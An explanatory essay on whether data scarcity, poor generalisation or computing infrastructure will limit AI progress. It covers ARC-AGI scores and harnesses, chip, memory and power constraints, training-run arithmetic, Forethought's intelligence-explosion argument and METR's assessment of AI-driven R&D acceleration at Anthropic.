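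Yarrow asks how AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, would cope with an expert who tried a tactic absent from its training. Much professional work also changes in unfamiliar ways, and a system that needs thousands of examples to learn each change will always be behind.

### How much practice people and machines need

The gap in sample efficiency, meaning how little practice a learner needs to reach a given skill, looks enormous in the usual comparisons:

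| Skill | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II at expert level | perhaps 30,000 hours (eight hours a day for ten years) | AlphaStar: 971,000 recorded human games, then 60,000 years of play against itself |
| Driving | about 45 hours of lessons and 22 of practice for a British learner | Waymo: some 20 million miles on roads and over 10 billion in simulation by 2020 |
| Language | at most about 85 million words heard by age 12 | 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, about 22 trillion for the smaller K2 models |

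The AlphaStar figures come from Yarrow. Thirty thousand hours is about 3.4 years, so the program's play against itself lasted nearly 18,000 times as long. At ten minutes a game, the recorded games add another 18.5 years. Yarrow puts the recorded games alone at 1,000 to 10,000 times what a person needs to reach a comparable level, which implies that a person could reach it in 16 to 160 hours. Sixteen hours seems too short.

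A learner who averages 30 miles an hour covers about 2,000 miles, a ten-thousandth of Waymo's distance on real roads. The word count is an upper estimate based on day-long recordings in family homes. At four tokens for every three words, that count is about 113 million tokens. The two models were trained on roughly 50,000 and 200,000 times as many.

All three comparisons leave out important differences. A learner driver has already spent about 17 years seeing, moving and judging speed, and Waymo drove many of its miles to check safety rather than to train the car. A child hears words while looking at things, touching them and getting answers. The trillions of tokens also cover law, chemistry, programming and dozens of languages, a range no twelve-year-old has learned.

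Evolution is the largest omission. Hundreds of millions of years of selection have shaped the structure a brain starts life with, so in Chollet's terms a person's $P$ is far from zero. Sutskever answers that evolution may explain why people see and move so well, but not why they learn mathematics and programming quickly, since both are too recent. He infers that people have a better learning algorithm. The size of the genome offers some support for this. The genome holds about 3 billion letters, or less than a gigabyte, while the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up about 64 gigabytes. Evolution can't have passed down much detailed knowledge in so little space, although it could have passed down a good way of learning.

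The comparisons also start the machine from random weights. A trained model can learn within a single session, from examples or by trying things out, without changing its weights. Chollet's tests measure this kind of learning, which is arguably closer to how an adult learns a new card game.

### The three ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published the first test with his 2019 paper and later co-founded ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the format. Each task shows two to six pairs of small coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might make objects fall, or remove everything except the largest shape. The system then has to apply the rule to a new grid. Every task has a different rule. To minimise the effect of differences in prior knowledge, the tasks need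 only basic notions such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

OpenAI's GPT-3 solved none of these tasks in 2020, and its GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5%. It made 1,024 attempts at each task and compared them to choose its answer, and OpenAI had trained it on most of the public practice tasks. Chollet still called the result a genuine breakthrough.

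ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids of the first test but often combines several rules in one task. ARC Prize reports that the best entry in that year's contest solved 24% of tasks at $0.20 per task. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on the first test, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 simple turn-based games in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and even the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. If a capable human needs $h$ actions to complete a level and the AI system needs $a$, the system's score for that level is

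$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A system that takes 25% more actions than the human scores 64%, and one that takes twice as many scores 25%. Later levels count for more. The human action count comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, so a typical person would also score below 100%. A score of 60% doesn't mean a model solved 60% of the games, and very low scores partly reflect how heavily the formula penalises extra actions.

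The Decoder gives the scores at launch, and Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives several of the later ones:

| Model | Developer | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 0.00% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.25% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 0.26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.8% |
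| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 62.7% |

Astra also has a much higher score from the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, dated 3 September 2026, reported results under two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls, among other things, what it remembers between steps. With the foundation's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000. With the other, which preserves the model's internal reasoning between steps and condenses long histories, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. EconoTimes, a news site, was still reporting those two figures on 28 October.

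Memory seems to account for most of the gap. According to TNW, Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning switched off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had improved in the same way in July, from 7.8% to 38.3% by OpenAI's own measurement. The official harness had been discarding Sol's reasoning after every action, so some of what looked like poor generalisation was closer to memory loss.

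Whether the higher figure counts depends on what else a harness contains. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer, including Astra's, but rejects software built around the benchmark. An experiment with Duke University shows why. With a hand-made harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Strands Agents claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its own harness, compared with an official score of 30.2%. If that harness contains nothing specific to these games, Opus 5 was already close to Astra's level in July, but the higher score comes from the vendor itself.

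### Better learning or more practice

The rising scores could mean that models are getting better at learning, or that developers have trained them on this type of test. Cognizant trained a network of 75 million parameters solely on ARC puzzles. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one chip. The network solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. A system can therefore score well on the first test through practice, without general intelligence, and most of this network's skill didn't carry over to harder puzzles in the same format.

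Large models may have benefited from practice too. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and it hasn't explained the model's improvement on the benchmark. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of puzzle games, and found a far smaller gain over Opus 4.8 than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on the genre. According to The Decoder, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the weak result on one odd game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 5 did improve on Witness as a whole. Both points seem fair, and a handful of games is too few to show whether practice explains the gain on ARC-AGI-3.

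The case for better learning is strongest for Astra. The foundation tested it on unpublished games, so memorised solutions probably don't explain its score. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also observed that it wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and made up its own shorthand to track the state of play and plan ahead. This roughly fits Chollet's definition, and Kamradt, whom OpenAI quotes in its launch announcement, called it a step change in how efficiently a model learns new environments. The foundation nevertheless declined to call Astra general AI. Its definition covers any skill a person can acquire, and small games with fixed rules are a narrow sample of those skills.

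Evidence from outside these games is thinner. In November 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, could control robots on tasks it had never been explicitly trained for. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Outsiders can't check what related material was in the training data. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked the model to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. The model succeeded at the first attempt, although he knew of no public instructions for doing this. But the job was mostly programming, which developers train models heavily to do, and Mollick still finds the model well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

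The cleanest measure of transfer is probably a model's score on the day a new type of test appears, before anyone can train for it. The best such score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.37%. Better memory might have helped, but even a fivefold gain, which Sol got from better memory, would have left that score below 2%. Developers supplied much of what the March models lacked within six months, but only they know how much of that was practice on similar games.

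## The case that computing infrastructure is the main barrier

Better learning and more practice, the two explanations for the rising ARC-AGI-3 scores, both take a lot of computing. People who see computing as the main barrier argue that general methods have done best by using more of it, and that its supply now depends on chip factories, data centres and power lines that take years to build.

The first half of the argument is best known from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, and that general methods that could use more computing eventually did better. Someone who agrees with him can accept that data is scarce and transfer is poor, and still expect enough computing to solve both problems. *Trends in AI*, a set of statistics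 that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, also attributes progress mostly to scale.

### Training has outgrown the supply of chips

Epoch AI's growth rates for training and for the hardware behind it differ a good deal:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× | 5 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× | 7 months |
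| New computing capacity sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3× | 10 months |
| Computing per dollar spent on AI chips | 1.5× | 21 months |
| Length of leading training runs | 1.4× | 25 months |

The figures for power, from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and for the largest site's computing capacity, from an Epoch AI analysis in June 2026, both start in mid-2024. Those for training compute and run length start in 2020. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the doubling time for leading clusters at nine months, so growth in the largest machines seems to have sped up.

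Training compute has outpaced new chip capacity. Developers have made up the difference by training for longer and by using a larger share of the world's chips, but they can't keep increasing either for much longer. Epoch AI thinks training runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. It expects the leading runs to reach that length around 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years.

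After that, training compute could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. A tenfold rise takes 17 months if compute grows fivefold a year, and two and a half years if it grows 2.5 times a year. If spending on chips also levelled off, so that only the computing per dollar improved, the same rise would take nearly six years. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts a slowdown of about this size, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Repeating the scaling of the six years after ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. If present methods haven't produced general AI before the slowdown, it might take decades.

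GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, fits this argument poorly. *Power & grid demand* reproduces Epoch AI's estimates that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and GPT-5 about 6 × 10²⁵, roughly a sixth as much. GPT-5 was still the more capable model, so in at least this case better training methods outweighed a large cut in training compute.

Supporters can reply that OpenAI as a whole didn't use less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold in 2025, and the chips that didn't train GPT-5 were available for experiments and for serving users. But nobody outside the companies knows whether their training runs have started growing again. Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed models after early 2025, and the largest run it knows of is still xAI's Grok 4, from mid-2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If no larger run has taken place, the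 largest training runs have not grown for more than a year while models have improved a great deal, which would seriously weaken the case for computing as the main barrier.

### From the chip factory to the power line

The supply chain starts with logic chips, which do the calculations. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and Epoch AI estimates that it makes them about 16 weeks before a finished AI chip ships. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12% of the world's advanced logic production, so they could get more by outbidding phone and computer makers. That will be harder as AI takes a larger share. Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026).

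New chip factories take a lot of money and specialised labour. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, notes that TSMC's total capacity grew by only 8% a year between 2014 and 2023. Epoch AI estimated that capacity would grow by about 27% a year even if TSMC increased its investment by 50% every year.

About eight weeks before shipping, TSMC joins the logic to memory in a step called advanced packaging. This step was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. The shortage eased as TSMC raised its packaging capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. (A wafer is a silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once.) This precedent shows that a severe shortage can ease within a year or so once a manufacturer invests heavily.

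The current shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, which stores a model's weights next to the processor and feeds them to it quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, all three have practically sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and the machines in them. Newer chips also need more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 for the earlier H200. According to Epoch AI, memory rose from 52% to 63% of the four designers' spending on chip components between early 2024 and late 2025.

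Networking equipment, which connects the finished chips, looks less likely to be the main barrier than memory or electricity. Developers already link whole sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models trained across several clusters. The 2024 forecast treated bandwidth between sites as a fairly simple engineering problem, because laying more fibre costs little compared with the chips.

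A data centre with around a gigawatt of power capacity takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total power. In it, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, to pass a gigawatt in July 2026. But in June, Epoch AI didn't expect the second half of the site's computing capacity until November. The site's computers could draw 824 megawatts (MW) in November, or about a gigawatt with cooling, so the project seems to have been roughly four months late.

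Electricity has the longest lead times. The 2024 forecast gave about ten years for a new transmission line, five years in the queue to connect a new power plant to the American grid, and up to two years for a large transformer. Spending more does little to shorten these waits. Building enough gas-fired capacity to power one Nvidia H100 chip costs only $1,500 to $4,000, while the chip costs about $30,000. *Power & grid demand* calls electricity the defining constraint on new data centres. However, companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, and some avoid part of the wait by putting data centres next to a power source.

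Finally, computing infrastructure requires capital. According to Epoch AI, worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. In June 2026 it projected that in the third quarter the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings to keep increasing their investment. But an August study by Epoch AI, using Anthropic as its example, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

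Financing looks like a bigger problem over a longer period. Genewein and colleagues attribute the growth of the largest training runs over the past decade to a 1.5-fold annual improvement in computing per dollar and a 2.5-fold annual rise in spending. If spending kept rising at that rate from 1% of present world output, it would reach 39% in four years. Epoch AI agrees that such growth could continue only if AI greatly sped up the economy, but it doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly. Even with flat investment, companies would keep adding chips for years and the chips would keep improving.

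### How long a training run takes

The time a run takes depends on its size and on how fast the chips work together:

$$\text{days} = \frac{C}{n \times r \times 86{,}400}$$

$C$ is the training compute in FLOP, $n$ is the number of chips, $r$ is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. An H100 can theoretically do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual precision. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data or for other chips, so we assume $r$ is 4 × 10¹⁴.

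A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the size of Grok 4's, then takes 100,000 chips about 290 days. Including its share of servers and cooling, each H100 draws up to 1,700 watts, so the whole cluster needs 170 MW. The table varies the number of chips:

| Chips | Days | Power | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 1,157 | 43 MW | $0.75 billion |
| 100,000 | 289 | 170 MW | $3 billion |
| 300,000 | 96 | 510 MW | $9 billion |
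| 1,000,000 | 29 | 1,700 MW | $30 billion |

Total energy use is the same in every row, at most about 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours. At 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average price for data centres in the 2024 forecast, the electricity costs about $100 million. A developer that wants to finish sooner therefore needs a much larger grid connection and many more chips, but no more energy in total. The run on 25,000 chips would take over three years and be out of date long before then. Even the run on 100,000 chips slightly exceeds Epoch AI's nine-month limit.

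Newer chips improve these figures. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a site's peak speed. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis that belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and can supply 946 MW to its computing equipment. After allowing for cooling, it uses less than half as much power per H100-equivalent as a cluster of actual H100s. The example run would take 19 days if it used the whole site at the same efficiency.

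### Why extra chips eventually stop helping

The formula assumes that ten times as many chips will finish the work in a tenth of the time, but this becomes less accurate as a cluster grows. During training, the chips divide a batch of text among themselves, and each calculates how the weights should change based on its part. They then combine their results, update the weights and start on the next batch. The updates must happen one after another because each starts from the weights that the previous one produced.

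At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would train a model with 2.9 trillion parameters on 58 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as K2-Horizon used. If each batch held 60 million tokens, which is Epoch AI's guess for GPT-4's largest batches, training would take about 960,000 updates. On 100,000 chips, each update would take 26 seconds of computing.

Now suppose the chips are in several data centres across the United States. Epoch AI estimates that signals would need 0.11 seconds per update to travel around a fibre loop of 11,000 km. The data centres also have to exchange a correction for every parameter, which takes another 0.9 seconds if a single fast switch of the kind available in 2024 handles the traffic. If the chips can't do anything useful during that time, the run takes:

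| Chips | Computing per update | Waiting per update | Total | Total without waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 26 seconds | 1 second | 301 days | 289 days |
| 1,000,000 | 2.6 seconds | 1 second | 40 days | 29 days |
| 10,000,000 | 0.26 seconds | 1 second | 14 days | 3 days |

The last 9 million chips save only 26 days, and no number of chips could bring the total below 11 days. Using sixteen switches instead of one would lower that minimum to about two days, but only moving the sites closer together could shorten the 0.11 seconds. Chips in a single building also have to wait for each other because they exchange results within every layer of the network. In a very large cluster, these waits total about 0.4 milliseconds per layer for each batch, or 0.04 seconds for a model with 100 layers.

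Larger batches mean fewer updates and therefore less waiting, but only up to the critical batch size. Each update uses a batch of text to estimate the best direction in which to change the weights. More text makes that estimate more accurate, until extra text adds almost nothing. Beyond that point, doubling the batch doubles the computation per update without halving the number of updates. Epoch AI speculates that the critical size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, in which case a model eight times as large could use batches twice as large.

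Hardware failures also become more frequent as clusters grow. Suppose each chip, or the equipment connected to it, fails once in five years on average. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then have a failure every 26 minutes, and a cluster of a million would have one every 2.6 minutes. Because the chips depend on each other's results, one failure can hold up all of them while the system brings in a spare and reloads the last saved copy of the weights. A larger cluster therefore needs more spares and has to save the weights more often.

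These limits are probably still some way off. Epoch AI estimates that communication delays inside clusters would cap training runs at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, thousands of times the size of the example.

### The 2024 forecast against what companies have built

The same 2024 forecast estimated how large a run each of four constraints would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
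|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Taking all four into account, Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible, and that electricity would be the first limit reached, followed by chips. Such a run would be about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's and 5,000 times as large as that of Meta's Llama 3.1, which used 27 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Together these would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to roughly 6 gigawatts (GW).

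Two years later, construction is on schedule or ahead of it. The forecast was for single sites of 1 to 5 GW by 2030. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest so far, at 1,037 MW in November 2026, not counting cooling. In January 2019, according to Epoch AI, the record was 13 MW. If the record keeps doubling every ten months, a site will pass 5 GW around the autumn of 2028. Colossus 2 could already do about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months if its owner used it for nothing else, just above the bottom of Epoch AI's range for a single site in 2030.

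Chip production has also grown about as fast as forecast. Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips to grow by 30 to 100% a year and each chip to become 44% faster, so new computing capacity would grow 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. The measured rate is 2.5. The forecast required about 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by 2030, so that one developer could use a fifth of them for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Companies had bought about 20 million by the end of 2025, including about 13 million that year. If yearly sales keep growing at the measured rate, the total will pass 100 million in 2027, although the memory shortage may delay this. The shortage hasn't stopped rapid growth so far. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the chip company Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled in computing capacity between the second and third quarters of 2026.

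There are some signs of a slowdown. The largest site with a completion date in Epoch AI's June list is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Growth from Colossus 2 in November 2026 to Hyperion implies a doubling time of ten or eleven months, compared with seven since 2024. Epoch AI may have missed larger sites, because its data covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, but a gigawatt site due in early 2028 should already be under construction. Epoch AI also finds weak evidence that growth in new chip capacity is slowing, though the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations.

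The forecast is harder to check against training runs themselves. It started from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 and assumed fourfold annual growth, which implies a largest run of about 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026. Grok 4 reached half of that in mid-2025, ahead of schedule, but there are no public figures for the leading closed models released since. Epoch AI remains confident about the rest of the decade. Its report *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI estimate that the largest runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW, which could be well over the 6 GW in the earlier forecast.

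### What a shortage does to training

A shortage of computing is a strict bottleneck only if it means a developer can't do a training run at any price. This doesn't seem to have happened to the leading American laboratories. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the 100,000 chips in the example are 6% of that. According to Epoch AI, the power used for AI is split about equally among training, experiments and serving users. With a third of its chips for nine months, OpenAI could have done a run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the size of Grok 4's run, if it could connect the chips well enough.

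Scarcity has mostly raised prices. Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. The example run takes 694 million chip-hours, or $1.4 billion at $2 an hour, so a 30% increase would add about $400 million. A university or a small company might then be unable to afford the run, but OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, an older site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal moved existing chips from one developer to another.

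Developers may also limit their own training runs to serve customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and every new customer needs computing. The 2024 forecast assumed that the best-supplied company would have 33% of AI computing and could put 80% of that share, or 26% of the total, into one run. If only a third of the company's chips are free for training, the largest possible run falls to 11% of the total, less than half the size. At fourfold annual growth, this delays training by about eight months. More efficient serving may relieve some of the pressure. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

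The shortage is more severe in China, where American export controls have cut off most of the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has a computing capacity of about 105,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of that of Colossus 2. At the same efficiency, the run that would take 19 days on Colossus 2 would take about nine months at Horinger.

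## The case that none of the three will stop progress

People who think none of the three barriers will stop progress see scarce data, poor generalisation and limited computing as causes of delay and expense that researchers can find ways round. For example, a developer with fewer chips can often do the same training run more slowly.

Developers have done this at least once. Good web text was already scarce in 2025, and Forethought thinks this slowed progress that year. But the overall pace held up, partly because reinforcement learning had produced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted trend lines to four measures of progress since 2023. On three of them, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Supporters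 still need a reason to expect more such methods, because one success doesn't guarantee another.

### Forethought's argument

Forethought's essay of 8 September 2026 offers such a reason, dividing the future into three phases. In the first, developers keep scaling up until AI systems match people at AI research. In the second, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion, those systems improve AI software faster and faster inside data centres, while the supply of chips grows only slowly. In the third, AI systems learn the thousands of jobs in the wider economy.

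The second phase begins when a company's AI systems alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers alone. Forethought guesses that the two together might then make ten times as much progress as the humans would by themselves, because they are good at different things.

According to Forethought, a shortage of new text wouldn't stop this phase, because software progress means getting the same capabilities from less computing and data. Researchers need to run more and more experiments, but they can reuse the same dataset. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that progress could also keep speeding up on a fixed number of chips, because better algorithms make experiments and training runs more efficient. For example, if a new method needed only a quarter of the computing, a nine-month run would take just over two months.

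Generalisation matters most in the third phase. AI systems would by then have trained mainly on digital tasks, and present models often do badly on tasks unlike those in their training. Forethought replies that people confuse the trained model with the learning algorithm. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm mastered both games by training a separate network for each. The transformer's inventors designed it for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Forethought also cites human learning, which evolution shaped for hunting on the savanna and which people now use for string theory. It concludes that a learning algorithm discovered inside a data centre would very probably work outside it too, unless it was obviously specialised.

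If the new algorithm also learned from as few examples as a person does, developers would no longer need millions of records of every job, and the records could be as messy as the experience people learn from. Forethought sees four ways to reach that level of sample efficiency:

- a better algorithm for training a network from scratch
- better learning within a single session, which already takes far fewer examples than training does
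- synthetic data based on a small amount of real data
- a replacement for deep learning

Forethought is unsure about the first, because it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved. It still expects some combination to work. It guesses that AI would learn to do most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion.

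### The delays Forethought expects

Forethought concedes that two kinds of data shortage would slow the second phase. One is the human-quality ceiling, above which AI systems would have to use scarce computing power to make better data. Forethought thinks they could do this because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it.

The other is the lack of human writing about methods that AI systems invent, which Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Systems that match human researchers on current methods may fall below human level on new ones. Synthetic text could fill the gap, but models often learn less from it than from human text. Avoiding the new methods would mean giving up some promising ideas.

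Neither problem would prevent acceleration, Forethought argues, because each makes every step harder by about the same amount. Suppose that three successive generations of AI would take 12, 6 and 3 months to develop with ample data. The table compares a constant delay with one that doubles at each step:

| Generation | Ample data | Each step takes 1.5 times as long | Steps take 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long |
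|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Second | 6 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| Third | 3 months | 4.5 months | 18 months |
| Total | 21 months | 31.5 months | 54 months |

If the delay is constant, each generation still takes half as long as the one before, but if the delay grows, the acceleration disappears. Forethought gives plausible arguments for expecting a constant delay, and it thinks the paradigm tax would end once AI systems could learn a new method from a few papers, but it has no measurements to support either claim. Human writing could also become less useful as AI research moves further from anything people have worked on. Forethought would be surprised if the two problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

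The steps can't keep halving forever in any case. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), another Forethought paper, shows that capability could become infinite at a finite date only if the time for one trip round the feedback loop quickly approaches zero. That can't happen if every generation needs a training run of at least a few weeks, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

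Two further concessions seem more damaging. Skills from reinforcement learning still carry over only to a limited extent, and if that continues, developers may have to create data for most parts of AI research before the second phase can start. Developers have plenty of computer code but few records of how good researchers decide which experiment to run. Forethought says this could cause a significant delay.

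The last concession is that some new methods work better, or only work, in larger training runs. Forethought thinks that if algorithms would have improved only half as fast with training compute held constant, this "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. It reasonably counts this as a shortage of computing, not data, so the essay's main conclusion covers only data, and computing might still stop the acceleration.

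### From board games to untidy work

AlphaZero is a weaker precedent than it first appears. In both chess and Go, the program had the exact rules, could play millions of games against itself, and got a clear result at the end of each one. Few jobs offer all three. AlphaZero shows that one algorithm can master several tasks with perfect simulators, but it used an enormous amount of practice, which a sample-efficient algorithm is supposed to avoid. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* found no signs that language models are on a path like that of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, which far surpassed human ability through reinforcement learning in a narrow field.

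The transformer is a better precedent because the same design works for text, images and robot movements, which have little in common. However, developers still needed a large dataset for each, so this doesn't show that sample efficiency would carry over too.

Human learning is both general and sample-efficient, so it's the closest match to what Forethought has in mind. But evolution shaped it in a physical world full of noise and accidents, and people later applied it to tidier subjects such as mathematics. An algorithm developed in a data centre would have to move from tidy subjects to the physical world, which may be harder. All three examples are also successes picked with hindsight, and a fair test would include algorithms that worked in one field and failed in the next.

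Forethought's best answer is that developers, unlike evolution, can measure transfer as they go. They could develop an algorithm on programming and mathematics, test it on World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software, old government computer systems and a few physical tasks, and keep only what works on all of them. This would probably weed out algorithms that depend on a perfect simulator. It would work less well for jobs in which the result of a decision takes months to appear, since each test would take months too.

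Some data now exists on how current models handle untidy work. The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task (based on how long it takes a person) that a model completes with a given probability, typically 50% or 80%. The best-known estimates come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit whose tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on these estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied, and the gap is widening.

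These results are for trained models, so they can't show whether a learning algorithm would transfer. They are more of a problem for Forethought's first phase, because AI systems have to become good at AI research, which is itself untidy work, before they can discover the new algorithm.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, lists the material available to METR, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, and about 15 staff interviews.

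METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

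The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. METR also saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. That is close to the view that none of the three barriers will stop progress, but it covers only one year, and METR isn't confident about it because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in.

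METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic's rate of progress rose to 1.9 times its old level, and would have risen to about 1.2 times without AI's help.

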